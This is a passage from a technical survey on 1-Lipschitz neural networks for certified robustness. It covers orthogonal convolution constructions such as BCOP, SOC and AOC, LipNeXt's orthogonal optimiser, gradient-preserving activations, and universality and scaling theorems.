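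A convolution can stretch its input even when its kernel matrix is orthogonal. For example, let the pixels of a one-dimensional image form a ring with one channel, and let the filter add each pixel to the next pixel and divide by √2. The kernel matrix is the single row (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1 and so counts as orthogonal. If all pixels have the same value, each output is √2 times that value, so the layer stretches the image by a factor of 1.41. If the pixels alternate between 1 and −1, all outputs are zero.

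Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet (2021), in *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, trace the problem to the overlap between patches. The layer first copies the image into overlapping patches, which preserves lengths up to a fixed factor, and then multiplies by a matrix that reduces the dimension. Each step is harmless alone, but the two together need not preserve lengths. Since each pixel appears in k² patches, copying multiplies lengths by k. Dividing the kernel by k therefore makes the layer 1-Lipschitz, but the layer would still map the alternating image to zero.

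In a convolutional layer, the matrix that maps the whole input image to the whole output must be orthogonal. For 64 channels of 32 × 32 pixels, this matrix has 65,536 rows and columns, or 4.3 billion entries, although a 3 × 3 kernel contains only 36,864 numbers. A practical method therefore has to keep the matrix orthogonal without constructing it explicitly.

Achour and colleagues analysed a penalty that encourages convolutional layers to be orthogonal. It convolves the kernel with itself and measures how far the result is from an identity, using an amount of computation that does not depend on the image size. They proved that when the penalty's value is small, the full layer nearly preserves lengths, even on large images. In their experiments, the weight given to the penalty controlled a trade-off between accuracy and orthogonality. As with dense layers, a certificate would still require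 a bound on the remaining deviation from orthogonality.

### Orthogonal convolutions from small pieces

Block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP) constructs a kernel from pieces that are easy to check. The main ingredient is a projector, a symmetric matrix N with N² = N. It keeps the part of a vector that lies in some subspace and deletes the rest, while I − N deletes the first part and keeps the rest. If xᵢ lists the channel values at pixel i, then the piece outputs

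N xᵢ + (I − N) xᵢ₊₁.

One part of each channel vector stays in place, and the other part moves by one pixel. The two parts that meet at a pixel are perpendicular, so they cannot cancel or reinforce each other, and the norm of the whole image stays the same.

For a k × k kernel, BCOP chains k − 1 horizontal pieces, k − 1 vertical pieces and one orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels at each pixel, so a 3 × 3 kernel needs five matrices. According to Prach, Brau and colleagues in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, BCOP orthogonalises each matrix with the Björck iteration. Multiplying out the chain gives a single k × k kernel, which standard software can apply like any other. BCOP cannot represent every orthogonal convolution because it has fewer free parameters than the full set.

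Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) transfers the matrix exponential to convolutions. Take a kernel and subtract its mirror image, flipped in space and with input and output channels exchanged. The result is a convolution L whose full matrix is skew-symmetric. The layer then outputs

x + L⋆x + L⋆L⋆x / 2! + L⋆L⋆L⋆x / 3! + …,

where L⋆ means applying the convolution L. The complete series is orthogonal. SOC scales L to a spectral norm of 1 and, according to Prach and colleagues, keeps five terms during training and twelve afterwards.

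In the worst case allowed by this scaling, the exact exponential turns some component of the image by one radian (57°), as in the table. Keeping five terms of the series shortens that component by 0.6%, but keeping six lengthens it by 0.09%. A truncated series can therefore break the 1-Lipschitz property, as Lai and colleagues also point out. With twelve terms, the error is about a billionth.

Each additional term also widens the area that an output pixel depends on. Twelve terms apply L up to eleven times, so with a 3 × 3 kernel each output pixel depends on 23 × 23 input pixels. The original layer recomputes the series for every image. Boissin and colleagues instead combine the terms into one large kernel after each weight update. This saves memory because training no longer stores an intermediate image for each term. The gain in speed is limited, however, because convolution software works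 best with small kernels.

### The Fourier route

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves and, with suitable scaling, preserves lengths. A circular convolution, which treats opposite edges of the image as neighbours, acts on each wave separately. At each frequency the channel values form a vector of c complex numbers, and the convolution multiplies this vector by a c × c matrix specific to that frequency. The layer preserves lengths if and only if all these matrices do. For the filter (0.71, 0.71) on the ring, the matrices are single numbers, with size about √2 for the constant wave and 0 for the alternating one.

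Any formula for dense layers now also works for convolutions, with complex numbers in place of real ones. The Cayley layer, LOT and BRO all transform the kernel, apply their formula to the matrix at each frequency, multiply the transformed image by the results and transform back. For an image of 32 × 32 pixels, they handle 1,024 small matrices instead of one with 65,536 rows. Lai and colleagues process only about half of these matrices, because the waves of a real-valued image come in mirrored pairs.

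However, the orthogonalised kernel no longer fits into k × k pixels and usually spreads over the whole image, so ordinary convolution software offers no advantage. The layer has to transform every image back and forth, even after training, and the number of matrices grows with the image's size.

### Padding, strides and channel numbers

Circular padding makes the proofs simple but lets the left edge of a photograph influence the right edge. LOT and BRO reduce this effect by surrounding the image with zeros before the Fourier transform and cropping the output afterwards. Cropping discards the part of the signal that the orthogonal layer moves into the border, so the output has a slightly smaller norm than the input, but the layer remains 1-Lipschitz. For ImageNet, Lai and colleagues keep the border instead of cropping it because this improved their results.

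Achour and colleagues proved that orthogonal convolutions exist for almost all architectures used in practice if the padding is circular. They found restrictions with zero padding or no padding. For example, a filter that shifts the image by one pixel only rearranges the pixels under circular padding, but under zero padding it pushes one edge out of the image, which can reduce the image's length as a vector.

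Boissin and colleagues note that SOC's proof assumes circular padding while its code uses zero padding, and they find the effect on the Lipschitz constant hard to determine. The mismatch appears harmless for the original layer with a centred kernel, provided that the code pads again at each term of the series. Cutting the convolution off at the border removes some rows of the full matrix and the matching columns. This leaves a skew-symmetric matrix skew-symmetric, so its exponential is still orthogonal.

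Most classifiers also reduce the resolution of the image from stage to stage, using a stride S that moves the kernel S pixels at a time and produces one output position for every S × S input pixels. With C input channels and M output channels, each output position has M numbers to represent C·S² input numbers. If M is at least C·S², an orthogonal layer can preserve all lengths. If M is smaller, the layer has to delete some directions, and orthogonality means that it preserves length in all the others. This happens in the common practice of doubling the channels while halving the resolution. For example, going from 64 to 128 channels with a stride of 2 leaves 128 numbers for every 256, so half of the dimensions are lost.

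When the numbers of input and output channels differ, the Fourier methods build a square matrix for the larger number and remove the extra rows or columns. For a stride of S, most methods rearrange each S × S block of pixels into extra channels and then apply a convolution without a stride. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme* reports that this rearrangement gives the kernel S² times as many parameters and multiplies the time to orthogonalise it by S⁶, which is 64 for a stride of 2.

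*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) avoids the detour with adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC). Orthogonalising the reshaped kernel does work when the stride equals the kernel size, because the patches then don't overlap. AOC therefore applies a BCOP kernel of size k + 1 − S with stride 1, then a kernel of size S with stride S, and merges the two into one k × k kernel. For a 3 × 3 kernel with stride 2, both parts are 2 × 2.

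AOC has to choose the number of channels between its two parts so that both parts preserve all lengths or both reduce the dimension, because in general a chain of two orthogonal layers is orthogonal only in those cases. For example, suppose that the first part copies one channel into two, each multiplied by 0.71, and the second subtracts one from the other and multiplies the result by 0.71. The first preserves lengths and the second reduces the dimension, so each is orthogonal in its own sense, but together they output zero.

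The same construction also covers kernels with gaps between their pixels, convolutions that process groups of channels separately, and transposed convolutions, which enlarge an image. The Orthogonium library uses AOC by default and also offers SOC and AOL convolutions and five orthogonalisation methods for dense layers, all through one interface. Boissin and colleagues test the layers by writing out the full matrix for 8 × 8 pixel images and computing all its singular values. The tolerance is 0.0001 for most methods and up to 0.005 for some. The tests also confirm that the library rejects the configurations that Achour and colleagues proved impossible.

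### LipNeXt's optimiser

Hu and colleagues wanted to train networks with a billion or more parameters, and they saw the formulas used to make the weights orthogonal as the main obstacle. LipNeXt has no such formulas. Instead, its optimiser keeps the weights orthogonal during training.

Let X be an orthogonal weight matrix and G the gradient of the loss with respect to its entries. An ordinary step, X − ηG with a learning rate η, would destroy the orthogonality of X. In two dimensions the rotations form a circle, and G usually points away from it, so only the part of G along the circle is useful. In any dimension that part is XS, where

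S = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX)

is skew-symmetric. Computing it is the tangent projection. A straight step in this direction would still leave the circle slightly, so the optimiser follows the curve instead and replaces X with X·exp(−ηS). The exponential is a rotation, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal.

Computing an exact exponential for every matrix at every step would take too long. But large networks train with small learning rates, around 0.001, so the exponent is usually small and the first few terms of the series are enough. Hu and colleagues measure the exponent by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They stop the series at the squared term if the norm is below 0.05, at the cubed term if it is below 0.25, and at the fourth-power term if it is below 1. They compute the exact exponential only for larger exponents. SOC cannot save as much computation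 this way, because its series has to produce the whole layer, while LipNeXt's produces only the latest change.

The short series leaves small errors. If the exponent has a norm of 0.05, stopping at the squared term can stretch X by up to two parts in ten million. A thousand such steps in the same plane would add 0.02%. The optimiser therefore replaces each matrix with its polar factor at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data). Without this correction, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 85.0% to 84.8%, and the CRA at ε = 36/255 from 73.2% to 72.3%. The correction matters more because it keeps the matrices close enough to orthogonal for the certificates to hold.

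A second stabiliser is Lookahead, which every few steps moves the weights halfway back to an earlier position. LipNeXt does this by adding up the exponents of the recent steps, returning to the earlier matrix and applying half of the sum. This is accurate as long as the steps are small. Averaging the two matrices would not work, since the average of I and −I, for example, is the zero matrix. Without Lookahead, the clean accuracy was 84.4% and the CRA was 72.4%.

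LipNeXt's published pseudocode omits a step needed to keep the matrix X orthogonal. The method uses a version of Adam, a standard optimiser that averages recent gradients and rescales each entry separately. The pseudocode passes Adam the projected gradient XS and puts the result directly into the exponential. But XS is generally not skew-symmetric, so the exponential is then not a rotation, and almost every update would make X non-orthogonal. The paper's update formula avoids this by multiplying by Xᵀ and keeping only the skew-symmetric part before taking the exponential.

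### Shifts in place of convolutions

This kind of optimiser works for matrices, but Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. Moving directly from one orthogonal k × k convolution to another remains an open problem. LipNeXt avoids this problem by exchanging information between pixels without a trainable kernel.

Each block first adds a trainable number to every pixel position, so that the network can tell the positions apart. It then multiplies the channel vector at each pixel by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts some of the channels by one pixel, and multiplies by Rᵀ. In the default setting, a sixteenth of the channels moves in each of the four directions and three quarters stay in place. The shifts are circular and only rearrange values, so they preserve lengths. Finally the block applies a second orthogonal matrix M, adds a bias b and applies an activation σ. In one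 formula, with p for the position values and 𝒮 for the shifts,

Z = σ(M Rᵀ 𝒮(R(X + p)) + b),

where X is now the image that enters the block.

Mathematically, the combination of R, the shifts and Rᵀ is a convolution, since it treats all positions alike and combines each pixel with its four direct neighbours. Hu and colleagues call the design convolution-free, but it avoids only trainable kernels and the software that applies them. The combination closely resembles a piece of BCOP, which also moves one part of the channel vector and leaves the rest in place. Unlike in BCOP, all the trainable matrices in LipNeXt are square and orthogonal, as its optimiser requires.

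Without the shifts, R and Rᵀ cancel, and the blocks no longer pass information between pixels. Removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%, and CRA at ε = 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting all channels instead of a quarter of them also lowered clean accuracy, to 79.0%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the network then loses information about where a feature was.

The choice of padding had a much smaller effect. Without the position values, zero padding did slightly better than circular padding (84.5% against 84.3%), presumably because the zeros mark the edges of the image. With the position values, circular padding did better (85.0% against 84.6%).

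### Which filters preserve length?

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel filter, with circular padding and no stride, preserves all lengths only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

The theorem is false as stated. On a ring of three pixels, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves length. Its squared entries sum to 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1, and its dot product with a copy of itself shifted one pixel around the ring is 4/9 − 2/9 − 2/9 = 0. The rows of the full matrix are therefore perpendicular and have length 1. Applying the same filter to every row of a 3 × 3 image gives a counterexample in two dimensions.

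The published proof correctly shows that the squares of the entries must add up to 1 and that the entries must add up to 1 or −1. The three-pixel filter meets both conditions. The proof then assumes, without justification, that equality holds in the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which would force all non-zero entries to be equal.

The theorem holds if the image is wide enough that the filter cannot wrap around onto itself. For a k × k filter, 2k − 1 pixels in each direction are enough. In one dimension, if a filter has several non-zero entries, a copy can be shifted until its first non-zero entry lies on the last non-zero entry of the original. No other non-zero entries overlap, so the dot product of the filter and its copy is the product of these two entries, which can't be zero. The filter and its copy are two rows of the full matrix, so these rows are not perpendicular and the filter does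 not preserve length. The same argument works in two dimensions if the entries are ordered row by row. A 3 × 3 filter needs an image of only five pixels in each direction, so the gap in the proof makes little difference in practice.

The theorem applies only to filters that treat each channel separately. A convolution that mixes channels can preserve length in many more ways, including the building blocks of BCOP and LipNeXt's own combination of shifts with R and Rᵀ.

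## Activation functions and what constrained networks can represent

Orthogonal layers stacked with nothing between them form a linear map, so a constrained network's nonlinearity comes entirely from its activation functions. The usual ones keep the certificate valid, but some use much less slope than the constraint allows, which makes the certified radii smaller than necessary.

### Gradient norm preservation

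Backpropagation computes the gradient of a score by multiplying backwards from the output, layer by layer, by the transposed weight matrix and the slopes of the activations. In a network of 1-Lipschitz layers, none of these factors can increase the gradient's norm, so later multiplications cannot restore any norm it loses. A layer has gradient norm preservation if it passes gradients backwards without reducing their norm.

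ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and slope 0 for negative ones, so it zeroes the gradient at units with negative inputs. If half of the units have negative inputs and the gradient is spread evenly across units, each layer multiplies the gradient's length by √½, and ten layers shrink it to 1/32 of its original length. The certificate is still based on a slope of 1, so it is too small, as it was for the stack of spectrally normalised matrices.

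The absolute value function |x| is the simplest example. Suppose the first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), which has spectral norm 1. MaxMin, the activation that sorts values in pairs, turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). Output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2, also with norm 1, then give exactly |x|. With ReLU instead, one unit is always zero and the other is |x|/√2. The two output weights must be equal to give the same result for x and −x. With norm 1, each is then at most 1/√2, so the output is at most |x|/2.

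Suppose the task is to classify whether an input lies between −1 and 1. The MaxMin network can use the score |x| − 1, and the ReLU network can use (|x| − 1)/2. Both scores give the same predictions, but at x = 1.6 the MaxMin network certifies a radius of 0.6, which is the true distance to the decision boundary, while the ReLU network certifies only 0.3.

A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, can avoid the zero slope that ReLU has for negative inputs. The function x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −x for positive x and x for negative x, so its slope is −1 or 1 everywhere except at zero. This function is −|x|, and the next layer can flip the sign to give |x|.

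Anil and colleagues proved a general version of the ReLU result. It applies to networks with a single output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and activations that act on each value separately, never decrease and have slope at most 1. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. The proof starts at the last layer, where the gradient keeps its full length only if every unit with a non-zero output weight has slope 1 almost everywhere. The activation then does nothing to these units, so the last two layers merge into one linear layer. The same argument removes each earlier activation in turn, back to the input.

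This theorem rules out only exact representation. On a bounded range of inputs, a deep enough ReLU network with norm-one weights can approximate |x| arbitrarily closely, even with two units per layer. The inputs start as a straight line in the plane. Each layer rotates the line until its left half lies slightly below the horizontal axis, then applies ReLU to both coordinates, with a large bias that keeps the horizontal coordinate positive and therefore unchanged. This moves the left half onto the axis and bends the line at the origin. A bend of angle β shortens the left half by a factor of cos β, which is very close to 1 for small angles. After a hundred bends of 1.8 degrees, the left half lies on top of the right half, and the output has slope 1 on one side and 0.95 on the other, whereas MaxMin can represent |x| exactly in one layer.

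### Activations that keep the slope

GroupSort splits the values in a layer into groups of k and sorts each group. MaxMin is the case k = 2, and Anil and colleagues use the name FullSort when one group covers the whole layer. Sorting only rearranges values, so backpropagation permutes the gradient's entries without changing its length. Sorting the pair (x, 0) and keeping the larger value gives ReLU(x), so a MaxMin network of twice the width can reproduce any norm-constrained ReLU network.

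MaxMin and FullSort can represent the same functions. Several MaxMin layers with permutations between them can sort a whole layer by repeatedly swapping neighbours. FullSort can reproduce MaxMin if a very different bias is added to each pair, so that the pairs' values don't overlap and sorting only reorders values within each pair.

Singla, Singla and Feizi, whose normalised last layer appeared earlier, also proposed Householder activations. These have a unit vector v, which can be trainable, and compute

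σ(z) = z if v·z > 0, and z − 2(v·z)v otherwise.

The second case reflects z in the hyperplane perpendicular to v. With v = (1, −1)/√2, this gives MaxMin, because the reflection swaps the two values whenever the first is smaller. If a continuous activation switches between two different orthogonal maps at a hyperplane, the maps must agree on that hyperplane, so they must differ by a reflection in it.

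A Householder activation on a pair of values is MaxMin with a rotation before it and the inverse rotation after it. If the neighbouring linear layers can be any orthogonal maps, they can absorb both rotations, so making the activation's vector v trainable does not enlarge the set of functions the network can represent. Any advantage over MaxMin must then come from easier training.

LipNeXt uses an activation called β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = 1/2, this is MaxMin in rotated coordinates, because sorting a pair (a, b) keeps the sum a + b and replaces the difference a − b with its absolute value. β-Abs does not need to compare channels.

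A learned spline is a piecewise linear function of one variable, with trainable slopes between −1 and 1. It can decrease, so the theorem about linear networks does not apply to it, and it can represent |x|. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) cites a proof by Neumayer and colleagues that spline networks have the same expressive power as the GroupSort networks of Anil and colleagues.

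The clearest experimental differences are therefore between activations that preserve the gradient norm and those that don't. In one test, Anil and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks to maximize the difference between the average score on a sphere of radius 1 and the score at its centre. The best solution is a cone with slope 1, which gives a difference of 1. The table includes maxout, an activation that keeps only the largest value of each group.

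| Activation | 128 dimensions, 3 layers | 128 dimensions, 7 layers | 512 dimensions, 3 layers | 512 dimensions, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Maxout | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding layers improved the ReLU networks only a little. MaxMin also fell short of 1 because it needs depth to do what FullSort does in one step.

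Anil and colleagues then trained three-layer networks to maximise the difference between the average scores of real and artificially generated handwritten digits. ReLU with spectral normalisation gave a difference of 0.95. Replacing ReLU with MaxMin raised it to 1.36, and replacing spectral normalisation with the Björck iteration raised it to 1.40. Making both changes gave 2.16, and sorting in groups of nine gave 2.31. Orthogonal weights and sorting thus work best together, as expected if either the weights or the activation function can shrink the gradient.

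The same pattern appears in digit classifiers with a permitted Lipschitz constant of 10. At the training images, the singular values of the map from input to scores lay between about 4 and 8 for the ReLU network and between 9 and 10 for the GroupSort network. The constraint also made the ReLU network closer to linear. In the worst case, about 10% of its units were positive for every training image and so added no nonlinearity.

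The effect on accuracy was smaller. With the Björck iteration, the test error on digits was 1.54% for ReLU, 1.25% for MaxMin and 2.06% for FullSort. FullSort can represent functions compactly but is harder to train. On CIFAR-10, large residual networks without a strict constraint did slightly better with ReLU (95.3% accuracy) than with MaxMin (94.6%). Sorting activations seem to help mainly when the network's Lipschitz constant is tightly constrained.

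### Approximating every 1-Lipschitz function

These experiments do not settle whether sorting networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. Classical universality theorems for neural networks do not help, because their constructions usually involve very steep functions. Anil and colleagues instead adapted the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which is commonly used to show that a family of functions can approximate all continuous ones.

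Their restricted version concerns a family 𝓛 of 1-Lipschitz functions with a single output on a compact set X of at least two points. (For a set of inputs in ordinary space, compact means closed and bounded.) The family must satisfy two conditions:

- If f and g are in 𝓛, then so are max(f, g) and min(f, g), taken point by point.
- For any two different points x and y and any values a and b with |a − b| ≤ ‖x − y‖, some f in 𝓛 has f(x) = a and f(y) = b.

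Then for every 1-Lipschitz function g on X and every ε > 0, some member of 𝓛 is within ε of g at every point of X.

The proof builds the approximation from functions that are each chosen to match g at two points. Fix a point x. For every other point y, choose a function f_y in 𝓛 that agrees with g at x and y. This is possible because g is 1-Lipschitz, so its values at x and y satisfy the condition on a and b. By continuity, f_y lies below g + ε in a neighbourhood of y. Since X is compact, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it, and the minimum of the corresponding functions, F_x, lies below g + ε everywhere. F_x equals g at x, so it lies above g − ε in a neighbourhood of x. Every x has such a neighbourhood, and finitely many of them cover X. The maximum of the corresponding functions F_x therefore lies between g − ε and g + ε everywhere.

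Anil and colleagues apply the theorem to MaxMin networks by showing that they meet both conditions. For the first, they run the networks for f and g side by side, sort the two outputs with a final MaxMin, and keep the larger or the smaller one. If one network has fewer layers, they add identity layers, which are possible because sorting values that are already in order changes nothing. A single layer satisfies the second condition, because a linear function can take any two permitted values.

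### Which norm the theorem covers

The norm matters when two networks run side by side. The combined network's first weight matrix stacks the first weight matrices of the two networks. If both networks begin by copying x, this matrix sends x to (x, x), which is √2 times as long. Dividing the matrix by √2 restores its spectral norm to 1 but also reduces the slope of the combined network.

The universality theorem therefore constrains the weights with other norms. For Euclidean input distances, every row of the first matrix must have length at most 1. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) writes this as a bound on the (2,∞)-norm, the largest entry that the matrix can produce from an input of length 1. In all later matrices, the absolute values in each row must add up to at most 1. Each unit is then a 1-Lipschitz function of the input under Euclidean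 distance, although the vector of all units may change by more than the input does. Stacking matrices preserves these row conditions, so the construction works.

The theorem thus covers Euclidean perturbations and single outputs, but not networks whose matrices all have spectral norm at most 1, the kind most researchers train. Neither set of networks contains the other. A rotation by 45 degrees has spectral norm 1 but absolute row sums of √2. Anil and colleagues left open whether GroupSort networks are universal under the spectral constraint, although in experiments they found no Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate. In 2026, Brau and colleagues still described transferring the result to the Euclidean setting as not immediate.

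### Residual networks with ReLU

Murari and colleagues proved universality for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. Their layers compute

x − τ Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with ‖W‖₂ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2,

and are 1-Lipschitz. The function x − 2·ReLU(x) is the simplest example. If W is the single row (−1, 1)/√2, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer sends (x₁, x₂) to

(x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)) = (max(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₂)).

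With a skip connection, ReLU can compute MaxMin, which sorts pairs of inputs. The weakness of ReLU therefore comes from its use in a plain chain of layers.

In their first theorem, Murari and colleagues showed that networks of these layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a compact set, if width and depth may grow. These networks can also exactly represent every 1-Lipschitz function made of finitely many linear pieces. However, the theorem does not limit the norm of the first linear layer, which maps the input to the hidden units. It only requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to guarantee in training. Existing implementations give this first layer norm 1, so the theorem does not cover them. Murari and colleagues suggest leaving the layer unconstrained and penalising steep slopes during training, but this does not guarantee that the network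 is 1-Lipschitz.

A second theorem has explicit constraints on every layer and needs only d + 3 hidden units per layer for d inputs. It uses the fact that any function made of linear pieces is a maximum of minima of linear functions. The network carries a copy of the input through all layers and computes the linear functions one at a time. The three extra units store the current minimum, the next linear function, and the largest minimum so far. The width stays fixed, but the depth grows with the number of pieces. As in the GroupSort theorem, each part of the hidden vector is 1-Lipschitz, but the whole vector may not be.

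### Several outputs

The theory is incomplete for classifiers with many classes, which output a vector of scores. The restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem requires the maximum of two 1-Lipschitz functions to be 1-Lipschitz, which is true for single outputs but not always for vectors in the Euclidean norm. For example, f(x) = (x, 0) and g(x) = (0, x) are both 1-Lipschitz, but for positive x their entry-by-entry maximum is (x, x), which changes √2 times as fast as x. The entry-by-entry maximum stays 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm, and Anil and colleagues extended their result to vector outputs in that norm.

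Murari and colleagues show that networks can approximate any vector-valued 1-Lipschitz function in the Euclidean norm, but those networks need not be 1-Lipschitz. It remains unproved that 1-Lipschitz networks can do the same, and Brau and colleagues know of no general result for vector outputs. Training a separate single-output network for each class avoids this problem. Each score then has Lipschitz constant 1, but the bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores rises from √2 to 2, so the same margin certifies a smaller radius.

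### Does the constraint exclude any classifier?

In regression, a 1-Lipschitz network cannot represent some functions, such as x² on a wide interval. For classification, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that the constraint doesn't limit which classifiers a network can represent. Every ordinary network g has some finite Lipschitz constant L. The network g/L is 1-Lipschitz and makes the same predictions as g, because dividing all scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

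The argument also works layer by layer, without adding units. ReLU and MaxMin both commute with multiplication by a positive number, so dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm and rescaling the biases to match gives a network of norm-one layers that makes the same predictions. Its scores are the original scores divided by the product of the spectral norms.

Béthune and colleagues also proved that if two classes are a positive distance apart, some 1-Lipschitz network separates them without error. As in the proof by Leino and colleagues, the ideal score is the signed distance to the boundary, and the universality theorem guarantees a network close enough to it. Béthune and colleagues' proof covers the networks in Anil and colleagues' theorem. They state that the networks in their experiments, which combine orthogonal matrices with MaxMin, are of the same kind, but the example of the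 45-degree rotation shows that this is not generally true. The experiments are therefore evidence separate from the proof. One network reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels. Another learned the distance to a snowflake curve with a nearly fractal outline, from 160,000 pixels, with an average error below one pixel.

Rescaling doesn't enlarge any certified radius, because it shrinks the margin along with the Lipschitz constant. Fitting random labels doesn't show that margins are large, since a prediction can be correct by a tiny margin. The existence of a good score function doesn't establish how large a network must be to represent it or whether training will find it. Béthune and colleagues attribute the poor reputation of constrained networks partly to badly chosen settings of the training loss.

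In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) accept that classifiers with strong Lipschitz guarantees exist, but they find theoretical and practical limits in the methods for computing the constant. According to Anil and colleagues, Huster's team proved that ReLU networks cannot approximate even |x| if every weight matrix is bounded in the maximum norm.

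This is consistent with the rescaling argument. The two networks that separated inputs inside and outside the interval from −1 to 1 made identical predictions, but the ReLU network's certified radius was only half the true radius. Layer-by-layer bounds reduce a ReLU network's slope, and therefore its certified radius, even where they don't reduce its accuracy. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much accuracy a network must give up to gain useful radii.

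### How large the network must be

*Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (Hong and Kratsios, 2024) constructs ordinary ReLU networks that approximate any Lipschitz function on the unit cube without exceeding its Lipschitz constant. This bound holds for the whole network but does not follow from multiplying the norms of its layers, so the construction is consistent with the impossibility results. For the same reason, the usual quick calculation, which multiplies those norms, would not certify the full radius.

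Their construction is shallow but very wide. To approximate a function with Lipschitz constant 1 to within 0.01, their theorem allows a width of about 163,000 for two inputs and about 83 million for three. The width grows exponentially with the number of inputs because there are so many different Lipschitz functions in high dimensions, and no design can avoid this growth for all of them. Image classifiers can succeed only because the functions they have to represent are much simpler than the worst case.

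A network that only has to fit a training set needs far fewer parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on how many it needs if it is also to be smooth. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples with d input values each. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is then at least

ε · √(nd/p),

where ε measures how far the model's average squared error on the training set lies below the noise level of the labels. About n parameters are usually enough to memorise n labels. To do so with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d, a model needs about nd parameters, d times as many.

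The theorem has three assumptions. First, the labels contain noise, and the model fits part of it. Second, the model's output depends smoothly on parameters of bounded size. Third, the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with Lipschitz constant L takes values within about L/√d of its average on almost all inputs. Points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 have this property.

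Isoperimetry makes a smooth function unlikely to fit noise by chance. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L varies so little over the inputs that its probability of matching the noise in n labels well enough is at most about exp(−ndε²/L²). A model with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring a logarithmic factor in the exponent, so probably none of them fits the noise unless p is at least about ndε²/L². Solving for L gives the bound, which is that L must be at least about ε√(nd/p).

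For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. Shrinking a model from about 154 million parameters to one million would raise the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant about twelvefold. These figures are rough, because the constants in the bound are unknown and photographs probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. The bound also does not apply to labels without noise. If the labels follow a linear rule, for instance, a model with about d parameters can fit any number of examples without becoming steeper.

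## Residual, equilibrium and attention blocks

Many modern networks have a more complex structure than a chain of linear layers and activations. Residual networks add a block's input to its output, equilibrium networks define their output as the solution of an equation, and transformers combine parts of the input using weights computed from that input. Bounding each component separately gives poor certificates for these networks, or none.

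### Skip connections as gradient steps

A plain residual block computes x + g(x). If g is 1-Lipschitz, moving the input by some distance moves each term by at most that distance, so the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 2. The block reaches this bound when g(x) = x. The bound therefore doubles with every block, even though every g is 1-Lipschitz. Luo and colleagues prove a bound for networks with any pattern of skip connections. It is the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the constants along each path, and a stack of twenty residual blocks has 2²⁰ such paths.

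The average ½x + ½g(x) is always 1-Lipschitz, but it shrinks distances whenever the two terms move in different directions. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, keep the full skip connection and restrict g instead. Their convex potential layer (CPL) computes

x − h·Wᵀσ(Wx + b), with h = 2/‖W‖₂²,

where σ is ReLU or another activation that acts on each unit separately and has slopes between 0 and 1. For ReLU, Wᵀσ(Wx + b) is the gradient of half the sum of the squared activations, which is a convex function of x. The layer therefore takes one step of gradient descent on a convex function.

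A gradient step on a convex function does not move two points apart unless the step is too long. On ½Kx², for example, a step of size h takes x to (1 − hK)x. At h = 2/K each point x moves to −x, which preserves distances, and a longer step increases them.

The general proof is short. Let d be the difference between two inputs and s the resulting difference between the activations. Each entry sᵢ lies between 0 and (Wd)ᵢ, so sᵢ² ≤ sᵢ(Wd)ᵢ, and adding over all units gives ‖s‖² ≤ s·Wd. The squared distance between the outputs is then

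‖d − hWᵀs‖² = ‖d‖² − 2h s·Wd + h²‖Wᵀs‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − h(2 − h‖W‖₂²)‖s‖².

With h = 2/‖W‖₂², the last term is zero, so the outputs are no further apart than the inputs. Bounding the skip connection, the weights and the activation separately would give a Lipschitz bound of 1 + 2 = 3, rather than 1. The residual layers in Murari and colleagues' universality theorems have the same form. A CPL with ReLU, a single row in W and no bias is a Householder activation.

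Meunier and colleagues derived the layer by treating a residual network as the motion of a point, with each block as a short time step. Moving along the negative gradient of a convex function brings points together, and moving with velocity Ax, for a skew-symmetric matrix A, rotates them. The step x + Ax would lengthen vectors, but the exact motion and a midpoint approximation both preserve length. The exact motion gives the matrix exponential, which the SOC layer uses, and the midpoint approximation gives the Cayley transform, which the Cayley layer uses.

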